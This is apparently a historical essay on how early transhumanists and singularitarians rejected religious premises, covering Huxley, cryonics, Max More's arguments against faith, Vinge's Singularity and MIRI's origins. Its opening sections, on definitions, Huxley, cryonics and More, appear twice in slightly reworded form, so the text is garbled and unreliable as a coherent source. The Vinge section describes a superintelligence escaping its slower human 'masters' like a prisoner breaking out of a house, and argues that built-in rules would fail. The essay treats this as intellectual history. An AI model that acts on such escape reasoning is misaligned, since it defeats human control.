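# How early transhumanists and singularitarians rejected religious premises, and how the two communities diverged

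## The groups, the people and the religious ideas they argued about

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits on lifespan, intelligence and mood. It became an organised movement in California at the end of the 1980s, when a small group who called themselves Extropians started a magazine, an institute and an email list. Singularitarianism grew up inside that movement about ten years later. Its adherents expected a break in history, which they called "the Singularity", when someone built a mind greater than any human one, and they wanted to help bring it about. Much of today's AI safety work, the research and advocacy aimed at preventing advanced AI from causing great harm, descends from the singularitarians.

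Few people in either community had a religion. More, who founded the first transhumanist organisation, writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that the vast majority of transhumanists identify with no religion. Yet the hope of ending death and misery is close to what religions have promised, and critics soon joked about the "rapture of the nerds". The two communities may have kept some religious ideas while rejecting others, so it helps to consider each idea separately.

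Faith is trust in a claim, or in whoever makes it, beyond what the evidence supports. A Christian who accepts the resurrection on the word of the gospels has faith in this sense, though many believers would call faith loyalty to a person and find this definition thin. An afterlife is a person's continued life after the body dies. A widow who expects to see her husband again in heaven believes in one. Salvation is rescue from a condition that people cannot escape by their own efforts, as when a Christian holds that Christ's death freed her from sin. Apocalypse ordinarily means catastrophe, but in religion it means the end of the present world and the arrival of a better one. The Book of Revelation describes both, with plagues and battles followed by a new heaven and a new earth. Millennialism is the expectation that such a change will come soon and be sudden and total.

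Providence is probably the least familiar of these words and the one that most of the later argument is about. It is the belief that God, or some other order in the world, keeps events from going irreparably wrong. A farmer who loses a harvest and says that God must have his reasons is trusting in providence. An atheist who reads bad news and feels sure that history will come right in the end is also trusting in providence, in a way, but has moved that trust from God to progress. Others have moved it to markets, evolution or intelligence. This is called secular providence.

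### Julian Huxley's religion without God

Julian Huxley (1887–1975), who first made "transhumanism" widely known, thought that humanity needed a new religion. He was a British evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO. As early as 1918 he complained that freethinkers had no purpose higher than humankind, as Dunér (2025) recounts in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*. In his book *Religion Without Revelation* (1927) he proposed giving up revelation and the personal God but keeping religious feeling, which he wanted to direct toward progress, science and humanity itself.

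Huxley argued against God by tracing the history of the idea, in a 1951 lecture he reprinted in his essay collection *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957). In his account, people first took sacred power to be spread through striking objects and rituals. Then they imagined something like a person inside each sacred thing, with a will and emotions. As they learned how matter behaves, they moved these persons from inside things to behind them, which made them gods, and eventually they reduced the gods to one. Huxley treated each step as a hypothesis about the source of a real experience. The earlier hypotheses had failed, he thought, and God too was becoming "an erroneous hypothesis in all aspects of reality". But he still considered the sense of the sacred an important part of reality, and he argued that orthodox Marxists and hard-shell rationalists were wrong to throw it out along with God.

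A believer can answer that explaining how people came to an idea does not show that the idea is false. Huxley also argued that nobody can verify theism objectively, but that shows at most that theism is not science.

Huxley replaced God with what he called first scientific humanism, then evolutionary humanism, and finally transhumanism. He defined evolutionary progress as a gain in a living thing's control over its surroundings and its independence of them. Such progress is rare. Huxley believed that in most lines of descent natural selection had reached physiological limits, such as how large a body can grow or how efficiently it can use its food. He could find only one large-scale advance in the last ten million years, the evolution of human beings, so he thought any further advance would have to come from people. His essay *Transhumanism*, which also came out in 1957, compares mankind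 to a man who finds himself "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", without having been asked whether he wanted the job and without being able to resign.

The essay has surprisingly little technology, as the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) points out in the encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism*. Huxley asked for handsome towns, a population policy, better education and "techniques of spiritual development". He wondered why people who can learn tennis could not also learn mystical ecstasy.

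He also wrote constantly of destiny, by which he usually meant a task that the species might fail. But he also forecast that the coming unrest over unfulfilled human possibilities would start out unpleasant and end up beneficial, which is closer to a promise. Some years earlier, in November 1942, his brother, the novelist Aldous Huxley, had written to Julian that any religion occupied with a better future risks becoming ruthless, since people will behave terribly for the sake of a distant goal.

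Huxley first wrote the word "transhumanism" in a private note of 11 February 1951, with a reference to T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*, and first used it in public that April, in the lecture about God. The French engineer Jean Coutrot had already used the word in 1937 and the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall in 1940, each with a meaning of his own. Many scholars wrongly date the word to 1927, a mistake Dunér traces to a revised edition of *Religion Without Revelation* that appeared in the same year as the essay.

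### Cryonics, uploading and the Extropians

More, the founder of the movement that later took the name, maintains that it owed Huxley little. He writes that the modern movement coined the term independently and that Huxley's usage was discovered only years later. But Dunér found that More's list of recommended books in 1990 included one on life extension by the science journalist Albert Rosenfeld, which mentions Huxley's "trans-humans". More could therefore have seen the word, though the list doesn't prove that he did. In any case, the meaning had changed. Huxley wanted "man remaining man", while More wanted people to become something no longer accurately described as human, which transhumanists call posthuman.

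A more direct ancestor was Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher whose 1962 book *The Prospect of Immortality* launched cryonics, the practice of preserving the legally dead at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom retells Ettinger's reasoning in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Chemical activity stops if the temperature is low enough, and medicine keeps improving, so a body can be kept in liquid nitrogen until doctors know how to repair both the damage from freezing and whatever killed the patient. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw, and it became widely known that ice crystals do massive damage to cells. Later providers, of which the best known are Alcor (1972) and the Cryonics Institute (1976), infuse the body with chemicals that suppress the ice, but nobody has yet revived a patient.

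Ettinger wrote of "transhumanity" in 1972. Around the same time F. M. Esfandiary, an Iranian-American writer who taught at the New School for Social Research in New York, began to popularise "transhuman", by which he meant a transitional human, someone becoming posthuman. He later renamed himself FM-2030. His book *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) listed the signs of a transhuman, including prostheses, plastic surgery, frequent world travel and the absence of religious belief. Bostrom remarks that nobody ever satisfactorily explained why plastic surgery and frequent flying should bring a person closer to posthumanity. FM-2030 died in July 2000, and Alcor has his body.

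Max More was born Max O'Connor in Britain and moved to California to take a doctorate in philosophy. He chose his new surname as a reminder always to improve. In 1988 he and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy*. Bell had coined the title as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder, and the two men meant it as a metaphor for growth in intelligence, vitality and order. In 1990 More published the essay that defined transhumanism in its present sense, in which he argued that a philosophy of life could serve some of the purposes of a religion without faith or a higher power. The Extropians email list followed in 1991. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* gives 1988 as the year the institute was founded, while Bostrom gives 1992. The later date is probably right, and 1988 seems to be the magazine's founding year.

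## The groups, the people and the religious ideas they argued about

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the present human limits of lifespan, intelligence and mood. It became an organised movement in California at the end of the 1980s, when a small group who called themselves Extropians started a magazine, an institute and an email list. Singularitarianism developed within that movement about ten years later. Singularitarians expected someone to create a mind greater than any human one, and expected a break in history when that happened. They called this event "the Singularity" and wanted to help bring it about. Much of today's AI safety work, meaning research and advocacy to prevent advanced AI from causing great harm, descends from the singularitarians.

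Few people in either community had a religion. More, who co-founded the first transhumanist organisation, writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that the vast majority of transhumanists identify with none. Yet the end to death and misery that the communities hoped for is close to what religions have promised, and critics joked about the "rapture of the nerds". A person can reject one religious idea and keep another, so it helps to consider the ideas separately to see what the two communities rejected and what they may have kept.

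Faith is trust in a claim, or in whoever makes it, beyond what the evidence supports. A Christian who accepts the resurrection on the word of the gospels has faith in this sense, though many believers would find this definition thin and call faith loyalty to a person. An afterlife is a person's continued life after the body dies. A widow who expects to see her husband again in heaven believes in one. Salvation is rescue from a condition that people cannot escape by their own efforts, as when a Christian holds that Christ's death has freed her from sin. Apocalypse means catastrophe in ordinary speech, but in religion it means the end of the present world and the arrival of a better one. In the Book of Revelation, plagues and battles come first, then a new heaven and a new earth. Millennialism is the expectation that such a change will come soon and will be sudden and total.

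Providence is probably the least familiar of these words, and much of the later argument depends on it. It is the belief that God, or some other order in the world, keeps events from going irreparably wrong. A farmer who loses a harvest and says that God must have his reasons is trusting in providence. An atheist who reads bad news and feels sure that history will come right in the end is, in a way, doing the same. This trust is called secular providence when people move it from God to progress, as this atheist has, or to markets, evolution or intelligence, as others have.

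### Julian Huxley's religion without God

Julian Huxley (1887–1975), who first made the word "transhumanism" widely known, thought that humanity needed a new religion. He was a British evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) recounts that he was already complaining in 1918 that freethinkers had no purpose higher than humankind. In *Religion Without Revelation* (1927), he proposed giving up revelation and the personal God but keeping religious feeling, which he wanted to direct toward progress, science and humanity itself.

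Huxley based his case against God on the history of religion in a 1951 lecture, reprinted in his essay collection *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957). He argued that people first believed sacred power was spread through striking objects and rituals. Then they imagined something like a person inside each sacred thing, with a will and emotions. As they learned how matter behaves, they moved these persons from inside things to behind them, which made them gods, and eventually they reduced the gods to one. Huxley treated each step as a hypothesis about the source of a real experience. The earlier hypotheses had failed, and now God too was becoming "an erroneous hypothesis in all aspects of reality". But he argued that the experience itself, the sense of the sacred, was an important part of reality, and that orthodox Marxists and hard-shell rationalists were wrong to reject it along with God.

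A believer can answer that an account of how people came to an idea does not show that it is false. Huxley also argued that nobody can verify theism objectively, but that shows at most that theism is not science.

Huxley replaced God with what he called first scientific humanism, then evolutionary humanism, and finally transhumanism. He defined evolutionary progress as a gain in a living thing's control over its surroundings and its independence of them. He thought such progress was rare because, in most lines of descent, natural selection had reached the limits of physiology, such as how large a body can grow or how efficient its metabolism can become. He could find only one large-scale advance in the last ten million years, the evolution of human beings, and concluded that any further progress would depend on people. In his essay *Transhumanism*, published in the 1957 collection, he wrote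 that mankind had suddenly become "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", without being asked and without being able to refuse.

Huxley's essay says surprisingly little about technology, as the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) points out in the encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism*. Huxley asked for handsome towns, a population policy, better education and "techniques of spiritual development". He wondered why people couldn't learn mystical ecstasy as they learn tennis.

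He also wrote constantly of destiny, though his meaning shifted. Most of the time he meant an assignment, which the species might fail to carry out. But he also forecast that the coming unrest over unfulfilled human possibilities would be unpleasant at first and beneficent in the end, which is closer to a promise. His brother, the novelist Aldous Huxley, had already warned Julian in November 1942 that any religion occupied with a better future risks becoming ruthless, since people will behave terribly for the sake of a distant goal.

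Huxley first wrote the word "transhumanism" in a private note of 11 February 1951, alluding to T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*. He first used it in public that April, in the lecture in which he dismissed God. The French engineer Jean Coutrot had already used the word in 1937, and the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall in 1940. Many scholars wrongly date it to 1927, a mistake Dunér traces to a revised edition of *Religion Without Revelation* that appeared in the same year as the essay.

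### Cryonics, uploading and the Extropians

More, who founded the modern transhumanist movement, writes that it coined the term independently and that Huxley's usage came to light only years later. Dunér found, however, that More's 1990 list of recommended books included one on life extension by the science journalist Albert Rosenfeld, which mentions Huxley's "trans-humans". More could have seen the word there, though this doesn't prove that he did. The meaning had also changed since Huxley, who wanted "man remaining man". More wanted people to become posthuman, the transhumanist term for something no longer accurately described as human.

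A more direct ancestor was Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher whose book *The Prospect of Immortality* launched the idea of cryonics in 1962. Cryonics means preserving the legally dead at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) recounts Ettinger's reasoning. Chemical activity stops if the temperature is low enough, and medicine keeps improving, so a body can be kept in liquid nitrogen until doctors know how to repair both the damage from freezing and whatever killed the patient. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw, and word spread that ice crystals do massive damage to cells. Later providers, among them Alcor (1972) and the Cryonics Institute (1976), began infusing the body with chemicals that suppress the ice, but nobody has yet revived a patient.

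Ettinger wrote of "transhumanity" in 1972. Around the same time F. M. Esfandiary, an Iranian-American writer who taught at the New School for Social Research in New York, began to popularise "transhuman", meaning a transitional human on the way to becoming posthuman. He later renamed himself FM-2030. In *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) he listed signs of being transhuman, including prostheses, plastic surgery, frequent world travel and the absence of religious belief. Bostrom remarks that nobody ever satisfactorily explained why plastic surgery or frequent travel should bring anyone closer to posthumanity. FM-2030 died in July 2000 and went into cryonic storage at Alcor.

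Max More, originally Max O'Connor, moved from Britain to California for a doctorate in philosophy and chose his new surname as a reminder always to improve. In 1988 he and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy*. Bell had coined the title as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics, and the two men used it as a metaphor for growth in intelligence, vitality and order. In 1990 More published the essay that defined transhumanism in its present sense, arguing that a philosophy of life could serve some of the functions of a religion without faith or a higher power. The Extropians email list followed in 1991. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* dates the institute's founding to 1988, while Bostrom dates it to 1992; the earlier date is probably the magazine's.

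The list was where many people first met transhumanist ideas in the mid-1990s. Its members leaned libertarian and liked to coin words, which More (2001) collected in a lexicon. One entry is "deathism", the set of attitudes that accepts or glorifies death. Another is "uploading", the transfer of a personality from the brain to a computer. In the usual proposal, someone scans a brain in fine detail, perhaps slice by slice under a microscope, works out from the scan how its neurons connect, and runs a model of the network on a powerful computer. If it worked, the original mind would continue as software, with its memories intact. Transhumanists disagree about whether that would be the same person or only a copy with the same memories.

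### Vinge's Singularity

Unlike cryonics and uploading, which are offered to individuals, the Singularity would happen to everybody. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, the earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. The version most people read was his paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which defined the event as the creation, by technology, of intelligence greater than human. Vinge saw four ways it could happen: a computer might become conscious and superhumanly intelligent, a large network might do the same, people might become superhuman through close links with machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

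Vinge did not count accelerating progress alone as a singularity. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of technology speeding up toward some "essential singularity", but Vinge thought that without superhuman minds the result would be a glut of riches and no real break. The idea of a break comes from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965 about what he called an ultraintelligent machine. It is now usually called a superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human across nearly all intellectual tasks. Because designing machines is one of those tasks, a superintelligence would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good's hopes depended on the first such machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

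Vinge expected the condition to fail. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. Building rules into the machine would not help much either, because rules strict enough to work would leave it weaker than machines without them, and competition would favour those more dangerous machines. Vinge considered speed the lesser part of the problem. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would still not arrive at a human insight, so a mind as far above ours as ours is above the dog's could be strange in ways that nobody can now work out. Vinge therefore treated the Singularity as a limit on prediction, beyond which the old models no longer apply.

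There is little providence in Vinge's account. He thought the Singularity would come if it was possible at all, because competition would keep governments and companies from holding back. People could still choose how to start it, but he compared this to starting an avalanche, where it might not be clear which nudge is the right one. He thought the result could be human extinction, or something worse. Even the best case troubled him, because a mind that lived forever would have to keep growing and might end up with no fellow feeling for the person it had once been. He still closed with the physicist Freeman Dyson's line that God is what a mind becomes once it has outgrown our comprehension.

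### The World Transhumanist Association and the Singularity Institute

By the late 1990s some transhumanists wanted an organisation that was less Californian and less libertarian. Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 to include people from across the political spectrum and make transhumanism academically respectable. Bostrom adds that they hoped to free it from the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. The association existed alongside the Extropy Institute for some years. The Institute was still running an online summit in 2004, so Farman cannot be right that the association arose from its dissolution. The association still had its original name in 2005 and became Humanity+ a few years later.

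Mark Plus, from the same circle, coined the word "Singularitarian". More's lexicon omits it and credits Plus only with "evoluture" (1991), a half-serious opposite of "creature" for an organism that evolved. Plus did little with "Singularitarian". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, asked him for it and later explained, in a remark preserved on the Alignment Forum, that "I define the term to involve activism". In this sense, a Singularitarian works to bring the Singularity about. The inventor Ray Kurzweil afterwards titled a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", and there and elsewhere the word came to cover almost anyone who expects or welcomes the event.

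Yudkowsky's movement took shape between January and July 2000. On 1 January he published version 1.0 of *The Singularitarian Principles*, which described a Singularitarian as "a friend of the Singularity". The next three dates come from the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On 6 February the first message went out on SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", a mailing list about superintelligence and threats to human survival. On 27 July Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a community blog about thinking more rationally, which became the movement's main meeting place. The Institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

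At first the two communities were barely separate. Sabine Atkins sat on the Extropy Institute's advisory team, and the institute sent readers curious about the Singularity to Yudkowsky's organisation, while warning them that not all transhumanists found the idea useful. Today their views differ widely. MIRI now holds that human extinction is the default outcome of the race to build smarter-than-human AI, and that the only reasonable response is to stop. More writes that someone who believes radical transformation is possible and desirable cannot also believe that "we are doomed to failure or disaster", and that dwelling on catastrophes can make them look inevitable.

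Both communities had rejected belief in God, but they came to disagree with each other. The dispute may have been about providence, if transhumanists went on trusting the future to turn out well after the singularitarians had stopped. Or it may have been a more ordinary quarrel over politics, money and which problem to work on first.

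## Why the Extropians rejected faith and dogma

Max More made two arguments against religious faith in essays, manifestos and posts to the Extropians email list between 1990 and 2000. He argued that nobody has good enough evidence to believe in God, and that people who trust an outside power to rescue them do less to rescue themselves. A person can accept either argument without the other. The second probably mattered more to the movement, because More built his replacement for faith on it.

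Max More defined the movement in his 1990 essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy". He started from humanism, which he described as a philosophy of life that rejects deities, faith and worship and bases its values on human nature and potential. He called it "a major step in the right direction" but thought it kept "too many outdated values and ideas". More later explained that his definition grouped transhumanism with secular humanism and Confucianism, which have practical consequences for how people live without appealing to the supernatural. The essay closed by calling for an end to gods, faith and timidity. In 1991 the Libertarian Alliance, a British group, published his "In Praise of the Devil" in its series *Atheist Notes*. In it, More sided with Lucifer as a symbol of reason and of the refusal to obey.

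More also wrote, and kept revising, *The Extropian Principles*, a statement of the attitudes Extropians shared. In version 3.0 (More, 1998), he rejected revelation, authority and emotion as reliable sources of knowledge. He held that no person, institution or book could be the standard of truth, including the Principles, which he presented as neither final nor absolute. More saw dogma as faith organised into exact doctrines. He thought it existed in political movements as well as churches, and among the many scientists who accepted the established view when they should have been inquiring.

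### The invisible elf

In January 2000, members of the list were arguing about God again. In a post called *God, arrogance, and belief*, More argued that honesty does not require people to be agnostic just because nobody can prove there is no God (More, 2000). He used an example from a philosophy of religion class he was teaching. Suppose that an invisible, intangible alien elf lives on top of the Empire State Building and uses mind control to stir up conflict among people, so that they will be too weak to resist an invasion. Nobody can prove that this elf does not exist, but More did not feel obliged to be agnostic about it. He wrote that he was an "a-elfist", just as he was an atheist.

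The argument goes roughly like this:

- Nobody can disprove the elf, yet it is reasonable not to believe in it. So the lack of a disproof is no reason to believe something.
- Without a positive reason to believe a claim, the right default is to lack the belief.
- There is no positive reason to believe in God, and there are strong reasons for doubt.
- So the right position is to lack belief in God, which is all that More meant by atheism.

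More also objected to treating agnosticism as a middle position between belief and atheism. He argued that atheism is about whether someone believes in God, while agnosticism is about whether they know, or think anyone could know, that God exists. An agnostic can therefore be an atheist, or can say "I don't know whether God exists, but I choose to believe". More cited Pascal's Wager as an example of cold-blooded agnostic belief. This seventeenth-century argument holds that believing in God is the better bet because the believer stands to gain so much if God exists.

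His own answer depended on the god in question. He said he knew, by a standard that did not require absolute proof, that no all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good being exists, and he found it almost impossible to reconcile the Christian God with the state of the world. He was both an atheist and an agnostic about a mere creator who designed the universe and is not bound by its physics, because he saw no evidence for such a being but had observed nothing that ruled it out.

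More's elf example shows only that "you can't disprove it" is a poor reason for agnosticism. People dismiss the elf because it clashes with much of what they know and because More obviously made it up. A believer will deny that God is like this, and will point to philosophical arguments, testimony or religious experience. More thought these all failed, and reported that his students, once they thought for themselves, usually found no defensible argument for the traditional God. His case depends entirely on that judgement, which the elf example does not support and which he did not defend in the post.

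There is also a difference between lacking a belief and rejecting it. For example, nobody has evidence about whether the number of stars in the galaxy is even or odd, so nobody should believe either claim. Someone who thinks the evidence about God is evenly balanced is in the same position, and More's definition counts that person as an atheist. Some of his quarrel with agnostics was therefore about words. He came across the difference himself ten years later, as he recalled in *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, a talk he gave in Salt Lake City in October 2010. While reading Neil Gaiman's novel *American Gods*, he kept having to look up gods he had never heard of. He had lacked belief in them all along, but he couldn't have made any statement about them.

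In the same talk, More discussed a harder case, Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom argues that one of three things is true: civilisations destroy themselves before they can simulate whole worlds with people in them, they reach that stage and choose not to, or we are probably living in a simulation, in which case somebody made our world. More admitted that this argument uses only reason and reaches a conclusion close to theism, so belief in a god does not have to rest on faith.

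He still doubted the conclusion, for a reason much like the problem of evil. He thought a decent simulator would have improved on this world, for instance by building people so that they stopped feeling pain after ten minutes of torture. His doubt rested partly on optimism about moral progress. More expected advanced beings to be decent because he believed that moral behaviour has improved through history and will probably go on improving.

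### Whether faith makes people passive

More stated the argument about conduct most briefly in version 3.0 of the Principles. He defined faith in a better future as trusting some outside power, "whether God, State, or even extraterrestrials", to solve our problems for us. He argued that such faith makes people passive, because those who expect to be given progress have no need to work for it. It also requires them to hold a fixed belief in that power and plead with it, which he thought produces dogma and irrational behaviour.

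On the Extropian view, an atheist who leaves the problem of ageing to the government makes the same mistake as a believer who leaves it to heaven. Max More suggested that this emphasis on personal responsibility might partly explain why Extropians were nearly always libertarians.

He made that suggestion in "Dynamic Optimism", an essay from the early years of *Extropy*, which Pavel Šuchmann translated into Czech as *Dynamický optimismus* (More, 1998). The essay has a better version of the argument because it explains the passivity, which More attributed to certainty. People who are sure of heaven need only believe the right doctrine, or at most follow the prescribed rules, so they have no reason to look for other ways of surviving death. Neither do people who are sure that death is the end and that nobody can do anything about it. More therefore criticised humanists who counselled dignified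 acceptance of death as well as Christians who expected to survive it, and he warned that some cryonicists were becoming too sure of their own rescue.

Few religious people believe that life on earth will turn out the same whatever they do, which would indeed make effort pointless. Many believe that God works through people and commands them to heal the sick and feed the hungry, so their faith gives them a reason to act. When a transhumanist blogger declared that everyone was now a transhumanist, a critic in the American journal The New Atlantis replied that "binding discipline is at the root of Biblical religion". Such arguments have not much moved More, who in a later interview with Inverse still described the religious outlook as one in which this world is a grimy and nasty place that people should wait to get through.

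The Mormon Transhumanist Association is an awkward case for More. Its members believe that God has ordained technology as one of the means of bringing about immortality and resurrection. They also "feel a duty to use science and technology", according to the affirmation reprinted on the Mormon blog Millennial Star. They have the kind of faith that More attacked, but it leads them to the conclusion he expected people to reach by giving faith up. One of More's favourite forerunners, the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola, was also a Christian. In a passage from 1486 that More read aloud in Salt Lake City, Pico has God tell Adam to fashion himself into whatever shape he prefers.

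More anticipated part of this objection. He conceded in "Dynamic Optimism" that a religion can overcome passivity if its creed commands some productive activity, but he thought believers would then pursue progress in a rigid and uncritical way. This second charge, that faith makes people inflexible, would I think be the stronger one if More had supported it. Someone who believes a rule is God's command has a reason not to revise it. But to find out whether believers are less flexible, one would have to compare them with unbelievers who have the same aims and see who changes methods sooner when something fails, which More didn't do. He quoted Tertullian, an early Christian writer who held that nobody who has the gospel needs to inquire further, and admitted that this was an extreme case.

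More also used the word "faith" in two senses. In "Dynamic Optimism" it means a belief that someone keeps without evidence, or against evidence that they cannot answer. In the Principles it means reliance on an outside force. More needed believing without evidence and sitting idle to go together, but they are separate failings. A patient who trusts a good surgeon relies on an outside force, but has evidence for doing so and is right to be passive. An inventor who is certain that his perpetual-motion machine will run believes something that contradicts physics, but he relies only on himself and may work very hard.

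### Practical optimism

In place of faith, More offered a habit of acting on positive expectations without relying on an outside rescuer. He called it dynamic optimism until September 1998, when some list members told him that the name reminded them of the "dynamic tension" exercises sold by the bodybuilder Charles Atlas. Others had thought it sounded like the motivational speaker Tony Robbins, whom "Dynamic Optimism" does cite, for a story about a general who described a retreat as an advance in another direction. In *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998), he proposed "practical optimism", which he hoped would sound active and critical and not at all new-age.

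Practical optimism is partly a conclusion from evidence and partly a rule to think positively. In the Principles, More pointed to faster scientific learning, higher living standards and the number of researchers working on ageing, medicine and computing, which he said was greater than in all of previous history. That number is evidence that people were trying, but weaker evidence that they would succeed, because nobody knew how hard the problems were. No count of researchers could support his statement that "the unknown will yield to the ingenious mind", which he kept from one version to the next. In 2010 he was more careful, saying that progress was real but not constant and giving Hitler and Stalin as examples of big steps back.

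But More wrote in "Dynamic Optimism" that optimism goes beyond an estimate of objective probability and includes a commitment to a certain way of thinking and acting. He described optimists as people who attend to the dark side of life only as long as this helps them move forward, who rarely complain, and who are suspicious of any supposed limit, especially one called sacred or natural. *From Human to Posthuman*, a transhumanist essay in the online magazine Telepolis, similarly rejects the stories of Icarus and the Tower of Babel because they teach people to accept their limits.

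More recommended all this because he believed it worked. People who expect to succeed try harder and persist longer, so they succeed more often, which gives them grounds for more optimism. Pessimists give up early, fail, and take the failure as confirmation. This seems right about learning a language or starting a company, where the result depends heavily on persistence. It seems much less right about whether medicine will defeat ageing before a particular person dies, because one person's optimism has very little effect on that.

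More also suggested in the essay that people should put effort into a goal in proportion to its feasibility multiplied by its desirability. If one goal is worth 100 units and has a one-in-ten chance of success, and another is worth 10 units and is certain, they deserve the same effort. Someone can follow this rule without being cheerful, working hard on a long shot while believing that it will probably fail. But the rule depends on accurate estimates, and a person who has practised looking away from bad news is likely to overestimate feasibility. More did not address this conflict between his rule and his advice about attention.

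He knew that optimism could become faith, and wrote that there is no sharp line between the two. He distinguished them by how a person treats contrary evidence, not by strength of conviction, since he was extremely confident that he lived in Los Angeles and that the Earth goes round the Sun. He recommended treating controversial theories as working hypotheses, because a theory can be useful without being true. Physicists, he noted, made an enormous number of correct predictions using Newton's idea of mass before relativity replaced it. He admitted that interpreting events more favorably, as the general did, can be self-deception, but he thought it helpful when nobody knows the correct interpretation.

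More's safeguards against creeping faith were weaker than his diagnosis. He sensibly advised people to review their goals and methods regularly and to show their ideas to others, but he meant fellow Extropians. He thought people who rejected extropian goals, or could not understand them, would be neither encouraging nor instructive. Yet those people are the most likely to notice if something is wrong with the goals. An article in the winter 1991–92 issue of *Extropy* took a similar approach, proposing a separate community, "Extropia", where members could pursue Extropianism freely. According to its abstract, the purpose was to protect "our hopes from apathy and doubt". Practical optimism was already meant to guard against apathy, but More had accused religions of protecting hopes from doubt.

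More's list of outside forces omits technology, though most people have as little influence over laboratory research as over the government. *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism*, a reply to the philosopher Stefan Sorgner, warns transhumanists against an unrealistic faith that technology will rescue them, and asks what happens to them if it doesn't. More's answer in 2010 was that each person has to work on the technologies, or on better relationships and institutions. He had also added a note to *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) that extropy is not a real entity or force, so nobody could sensibly wait for it to save them. But a programmer with no training in biology can do little about ageing except give money and wait.

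In November 1996 a list member asked More whether there was such a thing as too much optimism, and when it turned into blind faith. More told him to read the essay before asking. Another member replied that Extropians try to attain progress and don't sit back and say "Gee, there will be progress some day". This distinguishes optimism from laziness but doesn't answer the question about blind faith. In January 1999 More was still defending the principle, this time against Yudkowsky (1999).

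Others simply found it a comfort. In September 1997 a member wrote to the list that they were slowly dying, were falling behind as everything accelerated, and would be lucky to be alive in five years. Dan Fabulich (1997) answered by reposting "Dynamic Optimism", much as a churchgoer might have sent a psalm, and said it made extropy great for him.

### The complaint of contempt, and More's change of tone

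Not everyone on the list was hostile to religion. In November 1996 David Musick posted some thoughts about God, and Lyle Burkhead told him he had discovered "the biggest sacred cow in the Extropian herd". Burkhead called himself a "creedal minimalist" and something of an outsider. He wrote that he differed from the Extropians partly because he did not hold religion in contempt.

More (1996) replied, under the heading "Re: God", that this might separate Burkhead from many Extropians but not from all of them. He despised religion's blind faith, dogmatism, self-sacrifice, and habit of debasing the physical world in favour of a mythical one. He respected the attempt to make sense of our place in life and to find a code of values to live by. He disagreed with belief in an afterlife but understood it, because for most of history people had no chance of overcoming death.

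More's reply is fair-minded, but it leaves much of Burkhead's complaint unanswered. More respected the questions that religions address but thought their answers "mostly primitive". He despised self-sacrifice, which is close to the centre of Christianity, and he called the religion hideous in many ways, though he granted that it contains important moral lessons. A Christian reading the post would probably not have felt much respected. His point that Extropians disagreed among themselves was stronger, and he admitted that he had written the 1990 essay with some "lingering personal anger" toward religion.

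The Principles also became less angry in tone between version 2.6, in 1995, and version 3.0, in 1998.

| Subject | Version 2.6 (1995) | Version 3.0 (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| The record of religions | They gave people meaning but "suppressed intelligence and stifled progress" | More dropped the charge |
| What Extropians keep their distance from | "religious dogma" | "dogma, whether religious, political, or personal" |
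| The hope of heaven | "a desperate longing for an illusory heaven" | "fantasies of another life" |
| What Extropians prefer to religion | Practical methods, over "self-delusion, mysticism, and credulity" | "science to mysticism, and technology to prayer" |

More had widened the target from religion to all dogma and removed the historical accusation, which would have been hard to prove. He had not changed his mind about any religious doctrine. That April, in a thread called "Why atheism beats agnosticism", Erik Moeller had objected that militant atheism conflicts with the Extropian love of individual freedom, since free people must be free to be stupid. More (1998) answered that anyone may try to stop others from being stupid as long as they don't use force, and that he did so every day he taught a class.

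In the January 2000 post, he described how he taught. He admitted that "sometimes it's just plain fun to hack away at someone's religious views", but said he had outgrown this long ago and now did it only to people he found thoroughly obnoxious. In class he presented the arguments as objectively as he could, and after three or four months most students still had not worked out what he believed. He had tried both attacking beliefs and combining sympathy with hard questions, and he was certain the second approach changed more minds, though he doesn't seem to have measured the results. His gentler manner was therefore partly a method of persuasion. It was still somewhat condescending, since he attributed many people's beliefs to a lack of scientific knowledge or reasoning skill.

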